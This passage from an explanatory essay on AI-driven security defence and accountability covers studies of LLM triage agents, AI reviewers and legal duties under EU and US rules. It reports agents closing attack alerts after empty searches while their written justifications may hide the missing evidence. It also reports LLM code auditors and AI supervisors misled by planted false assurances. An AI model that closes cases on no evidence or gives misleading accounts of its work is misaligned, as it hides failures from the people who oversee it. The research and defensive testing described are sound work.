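The causal model and the competition between the policies both seem to prevent false positives. But the test included no version without the explanation score, so it cannot show that the score contributed anything. The researchers report that high scores coincided with strong evidence and agreement between the policies, but the score is calculated partly from that agreement. No human operators took part. The traffic was recorded, so it could not change when the defence isolated a device, and the test measured how well the system labelled cases, not what its actions achieved.

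The published rates imply that about 85% of the test cases were attacks. In a live queue, where attacks are rare, most of the system's flags would be false positives.

At each step of the published procedure, the system simulates or executes an action before it calculates the score. If the action has been executed, the score comes too late to prevent it and can only be used to review it. Elsewhere the paper describes the score as controlling whether an action may go ahead, so anyone who builds the system should calculate it before executing an action.

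### Closing an alert after finding nothing

An automated decision to close an alert may also go unchecked, because nobody may look at the alert again. In October 2026, Tsegai and colleagues published ALERT-BENCH, which tests language-model agents on this decision. They replayed four days of recorded computer and network activity, including a multi-stage attack, through a system for searching security logs. Of the 1,247 alerts in the test, 225 belonged to the attack. The agent started with one alert, chose what to search for, and then closed the alert or passed it on with a written justification.

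The researchers compared five ways of organising the investigation, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The simplest, which allowed three searches and a single answer, missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The others allowed more searching or added a review, but missed more, up to 70.2%. Newer models may do better, but any SOC can look for the ways these investigations failed.

Agents were much more likely to close an attack alert when their searches had found nothing. With ReAct, an approach in which each result guides the next search, the agent closed 98.6% of attack alerts when no search returned a record and 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may mean only that the agent searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour. Agents also searched about as much before closing an alert as before passing it on, although nobody downstream will catch an alert that was wrongly closed.

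Asking the model to review its own decisions made the results worse. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. With the first form, 74 of the 95 changes followed no new evidence, so the model had mostly reinterpreted the evidence it already had.

The full transcript of an investigation shows when a search was empty, because it lists every query and distinguishes searches that found nothing from searches that failed. The written justification may omit this information. Tsegai and colleagues did not test whether the justifications mentioned empty searches, and an analyst who reads "no related malicious activity found" cannot tell whether the agent examined fifty records or none.

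Instead of relying on the agent's prose, a SOC can count the records behind each closure itself and send an analyst every closure that rests on none. Across the five approaches, the agents closed 1,148 alerts without finding any records, and 211 of these (18%) were attacks. The share would be far lower in a live queue, where attacks are rarer. The rule would have missed 391 other attack alerts that the agents wrongly closed despite finding records.

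Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which divides the work among several agents. One directs the searches and commits to a verdict. A second challenges that verdict without seeing the first agent's private reasoning. A third either decides or asks for more evidence, and it applies a stricter standard for closing an alert than for passing it on. The system records every search, verdict and challenge in a ledger it cannot overwrite.

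AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the other approaches. However, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning, and AIDA missed four of the other five. In a second scenario with more varied attacks, it caught 19 of 20. The researchers have not yet tested whether analysts use the ledger or make better decisions with it.

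### Whether a second AI can do the checking

AIDA took 12.7 seconds per alert on average, so an AI reviewer could finish within a two-minute countdown that is too short for many analysts. On the main set of alerts, its judge overruled the first agent 31 times, each time correctly closing a harmless alert that the first agent had wanted to pass on. But the judge never reversed a decision by the first agent to close a real attack. In the second scenario, all three agents agreed to close the one attack that AIDA missed.

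*Trusting the Tool* found a similar imbalance in models that looked for security flaws in C and C++ functions with the help of notes from an analysis tool. The researchers had falsified some of the notes, using false assurances that a missing safety check was present and false alarms that an existing check was missing.

In a study of 11 model configurations from four vendors, false assurances significantly reduced accuracy in five and false alarms in none. For one DeepSeek model, false assurances reduced the share of flawed functions it identified from 75% to 64%, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms raised its accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the check and found it.

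In its answers, the DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances, nearly the same rate as for false alarms. The model could therefore usually identify false assurances, but it often did not check for them without being asked.

Telling the model to be careful did not reliably help. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but only from 38% to 45% on a new set, an increase that could be due to chance. A separate checker worked better. It tested each claim against the code and showed the auditor which ones were false. This raised accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% on new functions. A second model's accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, but this could be due to chance. In another test,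 the checker wrongly rejected 45% of the tool's true warnings.

These results come from code, where the model was given the whole function. A checker in a SOC has to search for its evidence, and it may find nothing for the same reasons as the first agent. It can also confirm a true but misleading fact. In the finance case, the note "login approved from a registered phone" is true because the thief had registered the phone eight minutes earlier. A checker has to check when the phone was registered as well as whether it was.

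Vendors are nevertheless giving AI a supervisory role. *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Microsoft's Guardian Agents, which monitor other AI agents for risky behaviour, restrict their access and contain threats. Before relying on such a supervisor, an operator should plant both false assurances and false alarms and count how many of each it catches. A supervisor that catches only the false alarms could save analysts a lot of work while letting attacks through.

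### A failure that explanations would not have prevented

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon software. Falcon works deep inside the operating system, so its failure crashed the whole computer, and many computers crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update hit 8.5 million devices. No AI made the decision to send it. The update made Falcon try to read a 21st value when it had only 20, a mismatch that CrowdStrike's automatic checks had missed.

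An automated defence changed millions of computers before their owners could check the update, but an explanation would not have helped them. They would have read, correctly, that the update allowed Falcon to recognise a newly observed attack technique, and this would have given them no reason to refuse it.

If CrowdStrike had released the update in stages, starting with 1% of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, and watched for crashes, it could have stopped after about 85,000. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many crashed computers could not stay on long enough to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Those computers needed a rollback that worked locally, such as an automatic return to the last working version after a failed start. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these updates and given customers more control over when they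 receive them.

Operators can limit AI containment in the same way. Suppose a company opens a new office, and the detector treats the office's internet address as unfamiliar and tries to disable 300 accounts in one morning. Each explanation could be faithful and convincing. If the system needs approval to disable more than ten accounts in an hour, the first ten employees still lose access, but the eleventh request shows an analyst that the defence is locking out a whole office. The limit would also slow the response to an intruder who had taken over 300 accounts, so it is safe only if someone is available to approve the eleventh request.

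## Records, responsibility and legal duties

An explanation that comes too late to prevent a wrongful lockout can still help show who caused it and what should change. This requires a record of the decision, and a person or body with the power to question the people behind it and impose consequences. European law gives some of that power to regulators, courts and the people locked out, but the EU's AI Act adds little because most cyber defences fall outside its strictest category.

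### The record of a wrongful lockout

Suppose the finance employee was innocent. He had lost his phone while travelling, registered a new one at 01:52 and started a backup from his hotel. The detector raised an alert at 02:12, an analyst approved the recommended response, and the system disabled his account. He got it back at 09:40, after his deadline had passed. The company kept this record:

| Field | Entry | What it helps to establish |
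|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | Detector version 4.2, lockout recommended at 0.85 or more | Whether a recent change caused the mistake |
| Inputs | New address, 8 gigabytes sent | What the detector knew |
| Lookups | New phone at 01:52, no response from the travel calendar | What evidence was missing |
| Output | Score of 0.90, "disable the account" | What the system recommended |
| Explanation shown | "Address 0.45, transfer 0.40" | What the analyst could have known |
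| Approval | Analyst's name, 18 seconds after the request appeared | Who approved it, and how quickly |
| Action | Disabled at 02:13, restored at 09:40 | How long the harm lasted |

The security manager can trace the mistake from this record. The software tried to check the employee's calendar for travel, but the calendar did not respond, and the analyst's screen did not show the failed lookup. The manager can ask the vendor why the screen left it out, and ask the engineer who configured the system why it recommends lockouts when a lookup fails. If the answers are poor, the manager can withdraw the system's permission to disable accounts or hold the vendor to its contract.

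The record has to contain the explanation the analyst saw, because running LIME or a language model again a month later may produce a different one. The vendor may also have replaced the model by then. Without the old version, an engineer cannot rerun the alert to test whether a working calendar would have changed the recommendation.

The analyst, the vendor and the manager all have an interest in what the record contains, so none of them should be able to edit it. A complaint gives someone a reason to open the record, but some people who are locked out never complain, and nobody complains about an alert the system wrongly closed. A company can cover both cases by having someone outside the SOC review a random sample of decisions.

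### Blaming the analyst who clicked "approve"

The analyst is the only person named in this record, so a manager who wants a quick answer can read that she approved the lockout and not investigate further.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. The term refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technological system. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but the control-room indicator showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the early blame fell on the operators.

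An approval button can put an analyst in the same position. The vendor chose what the screen shows and the company chose how many requests she handles, but the log contains only her click. The risk of blame may also affect her decisions. If she approves a wrong lockout, she shares the blame with the software. If she rejects a correct one and the theft continues, she may have to answer for it alone. Approving everything is then safer for her, but it means her approval no longer works as a check on the software.

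But a fuller record can protect her. Suppose it also shows that she received 40 approval requests in the preceding hour, or one every 90 seconds, and that the screen offered only "approve" and "reject", with no way to ask for more evidence. Together with the missing calendar warning, this suggests that she had no real opportunity to find the mistake. If her colleagues' records show that every analyst on the night shift approves such requests within 20 seconds, disciplining one of them will not solve the problem. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts accepted 54% of the agent's wrong "malicious" verdicts, so a mistaken approval is not in itself good evidence of unusual carelessness.

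This defence works only if the log contains the right facts, which ordinary logs often lack. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors is not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercised. The employer and the vendor usually decide what to log, and they have little incentive to record that an analyst's workload was impossible. Analysts should therefore have a say in how the log is designed and be able to mark a decision as "not enough information".

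A company may also add an approver mainly to reassure outsiders. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW, warns that too many people see human oversight as a panacea.

### How the EU AI Act treats security tools

The AI Act's most demanding rules apply only to "high-risk" systems. One high-risk category covers AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* (ai-act-law.eu) excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" from this category. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but are not binding.

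The European Commission interprets the Act in the same way. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude from the high-risk category, for example, an AI honeypot (a decoy for attackers) that identifies and neutralises threats in real time. A security tool is therefore not high-risk merely because it acts without human approval. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page also excludes a tool that monitors a power grid's communication networks and alerts staff to intrusions. The page describes this tool as independent of the systems that control the physical grid.

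A tool that can stop physical equipment is harder to classify. Suppose a water company's defence tool isolates a pump controller when it detects an intruder. If the vendor sells the tool only for security, the exclusion seems to apply. If the vendor also sells it to stop the pump safely when pressure becomes dangerous, its purpose is no longer solely cybersecurity, and the draft guidelines list a safe stop as a safety function. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms that the purpose set by the provider determines whether a system has a safety function. Which rules apply can therefore depend on how the vendor describes the product, although a mistaken isolation would stop the pump in either case.

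The Commission's draft guidelines are not entirely consistent on attacks by outsiders. They exclude components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties, yet their examples of high-risk systems include cameras and radar that protect the perimeter of an electricity site. The draft also limits the category to operators that a member state has formally identified as critical, so the same tool could be high-risk at one water company and not at another.

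Recital 55 does not exempt security tools from the Act's other high-risk categories, one of which covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. A detector that looks for stolen accounts does not have that purpose, but a product that scores employees' conduct for use in disciplinary decisions might.

### What the high-risk rules would require

Articles 12 to 14 of the Act cover records, transparency and human oversight. An operator whose system is not high-risk can still use them as a checklist, but following them would not guarantee a record as full as the one in the finance case.

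*Article 12*, on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and monitor its operation. Remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in camera footage, must also record who verified a result. The article does not expressly require other high-risk systems to record who approved an action or what explanation that person saw.

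Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That may be too short for security, since identifying and containing a breach takes about eight months on average, according to IBM's 2025 figures. A company that deleted its logs after six months could lose the record of an intruder's first login before the investigation ended.

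Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The vendor must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and known risks. The article does not specify an explanation method or set a standard for how faithful explanations must be.

Under the oversight rule on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output, override or reverse it, and bring the system to a safe halt. The vendor must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. Research that Raff and colleagues cite suggests that awareness may not be enough. An analyst with 90 seconds per request could be aware of the bias and still have no time to check.

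None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the categories listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure. For AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, they apply from 2 August 2028. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that Annex III systems already in use before December 2027 stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not the design changes. Security vendors update their detectors constantly, so they will need to know which updates count as a significant change.

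The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. But this right, set out on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, does not cover critical infrastructure. An engineer locked out by the water company's defence would therefore have no right to an explanation under this article, even if the defence were high-risk. The article also applies only where other EU law does not provide such a right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, therefore considers it relevant only to people who have no right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

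### Managers' duties under NIS2

The EU's NIS2 directive, its main law on the security of important organisations, places responsibility with management, above the operators who approve individual actions. It covers mostly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure, and applies through each member state's national law. Under Article 20, the management body must approve the organisation's cybersecurity measures and oversee how staff carry them out. Its members must take training, and each member state must ensure that these managers can be held liable if the organisation breaks the directive's rules on those measures.

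A board that approves automated containment therefore cannot delegate its oversight to the vendor or night-shift staff. Directors need to know how often the system locks out legitimate users, how many planted attacks it misses, how often analysts overrule it, and how quickly staff reverse mistakes. Article 21 supports this, since it requires organisations to have procedures for assessing whether their security measures work. Article 20 does not require explanations of individual alerts, and directors would gain little from reading SHAP charts.

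NIS2 also provides for the consequences that Bovens's definition requires. For the most important organisations, member states must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the directive protects networks and the services that depend on them. A regulator is therefore likely to look into an isolation that cut off a town's water, but much less likely to look into one that made a single employee miss a deadline.

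### What the locked-out employee can demand

The employee's best legal argument comes from Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Recital 71 mentions fraud prevention and the security of a service among the purposes for which a law may authorise such decisions.

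A lockout of seven and a half hours may not be significant enough, even if it makes the employee miss a deadline. An employee who lost his job because of the lockout, or a bank customer who could not access her savings for weeks, would have a stronger case.

Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so the employee may lose its protection if the analyst made the decision herself. A company could therefore cite her approval as evidence that a human decided, even if she checked nothing. Courts rejected similar arguments in two 2023 cases. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. An Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement in deactivating drivers' accounts for suspected fraud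 was much more than symbolic. A record of 40 requests in an hour and an 18-second approval could help the finance employee argue that the analyst's involvement was also little more than symbolic.

If Article 22 applies, the employee can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her uncreditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet said that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and argued that trade secrecy exempted it from disclosing more. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that she was creditworthy.

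The Court of Justice ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation must let the person understand which of their data the system used. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result.

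The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal matter as well as a technical one. If a company sends the employee a LIME chart that misdescribes the detector, the company has not explained the procedure it applied to him. The duty to explain falls on the company that controls the data, usually his employer, although only the vendor may know how the model works. The employer therefore needs a contract that obliges the vendor to help.

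The Court's suggestion to explain how different data would have changed the result is a counterfactual explanation, which can reveal exactly how much data a thief can take without raising an alert. But the Court offered this as one acceptable form of explanation and did not require it. The SOC could instead tell the employee that his account used a new address and sent far more data than usual, without disclosing the transfer size that triggers an alert.

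If the employee asks for more and the company believes that the answer would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much he may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Independent review suits security well, because the authority or court can check the full explanation without showing it to a possible attacker. However, the ruling did not concern cyber defence, and a detection limit may not be a trade secret. A trade secret must have commercial value because it is secret, which may be true of a vendor's model but not of a limit that one company has set for its own staff. Article 23 of the GDPR also allows member states to restrict these rights by law for certain purposes, including protecting other people's rights.

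### Guidance in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, and its main guidance on AI in cyber defence is voluntary for private companies. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) wrote a preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile for NIST, the US standards agency. The draft applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used set of security goals, to AI. One of its three focus areas is the use of AI for defence.

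NIST planned to publish a fuller public draft of its Cyber AI Profile in 2026. In August, its page for the *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026) still listed the profile as a draft. The name may also be changing. The *Cyber SI Profile* page from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, uses "SI" for "super intelligence". It also describes working sessions on the profile in spring 2026.

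The Cybersecurity Framework makes an organisation's leaders responsible and accountable for cyber risk, much as NIS2 does, but the Framework has no penalties. Consequences can still come from a regulator, customer or insurer that asks whether a company followed it.

In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies in Australia and other countries published principles for using AI in the systems that run industrial equipment. The principles call for human oversight, transparency and plans for when the AI fails. But CISA's 2026 guidance on intrusions by AI agents calls for faster containment, which leaves less time for a person to approve each action. An organisation can follow both by automating the lockout of ordinary accounts and keeping human approval for industrial controllers. CISA can order federal civilian agencies to take security measures, but it can usually only advise private companies.

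### Testing instead of explaining

Some philosophers think the demand for explanations is a mistake. Alex John London, an ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that proven accuracy and reliability matter more than explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had evidence that it relieved pain. Theories about why a treatment should work have often been wrong. London would limit AI systems to the tasks on which testing has shown them to be reliable.

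Maya Krishnan makes a related argument in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She finds the idea of an interpretable model unclear, and argues that people want interpretability for the sake of other goals, such as knowing whether an output is justified or whether a system discriminates, which they can often pursue directly. For example, a company worried that its detector is unfair to employees who travel can count the wrongful lockouts. If 30 of 500 travelling employees (6%) were wrongly locked out in a year, compared with 5 of 5,000 others (0.1%), the company has found the problem without having to explain any individual alert.

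Such tests, together with audits, narrow permissions and actions that staff can reverse, give managers and regulators a firm basis for holding people to account. If a vendor promises fewer than one mistaken lockout in 100, an auditor can check the figure and the contract can set a penalty for missing it. Penalising a vendor for an unconvincing explanation is much harder. Narrow permissions also reduce the harm from mistakes, whether or not anyone understands the model. Experiments support relying on these measures rather than on explanations, which often make people agree with a system more without helping them catch its mistakes.

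But tests say little about rare decisions. If a system has carried out *n* actions without a mistake, and its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that the record leaves plausible:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A company needs about 300 account lockouts without a mistake to be reasonably confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. A SOC with many accounts may reach that number within months. A factory that isolates ten controllers a year would need 30 years, and the system would have changed long before then. For actions this rare, the operator has to rely on simulations, human approval and what it learns from each case.

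London's comparison with medicine is also weaker in security because attackers study a defence and adapt to it, while a headache does not adapt to aspirin. A good result last year may therefore not hold today. Tests also cover only what someone thought to include. The Heartbleed detector that Jacobs and colleagues examined passed its original tests but failed a new one that an explanation had suggested.

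An error rate does not help the employee either. If his company tells him that 99% of lockouts are correct, he still does not know what to dispute, and a manager could use the same figure to conclude that he was probably guilty. To clear his name, he needs to know that the system reacted to his hotel's address and to a backup, and that it had no information that he was travelling. A general accuracy figure would also be insufficient under the Court of Justice's ruling, because it does not describe how the system used his data.

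The error rate also depends on records of individual cases, because somebody has to decide whether each lockout stopped a thief or an innocent person. If a locked-out contractor never calls the help desk, the company may count the lockout as a success. An auditor can find such mistakes only by checking a sample of the apparent successes against the evidence.
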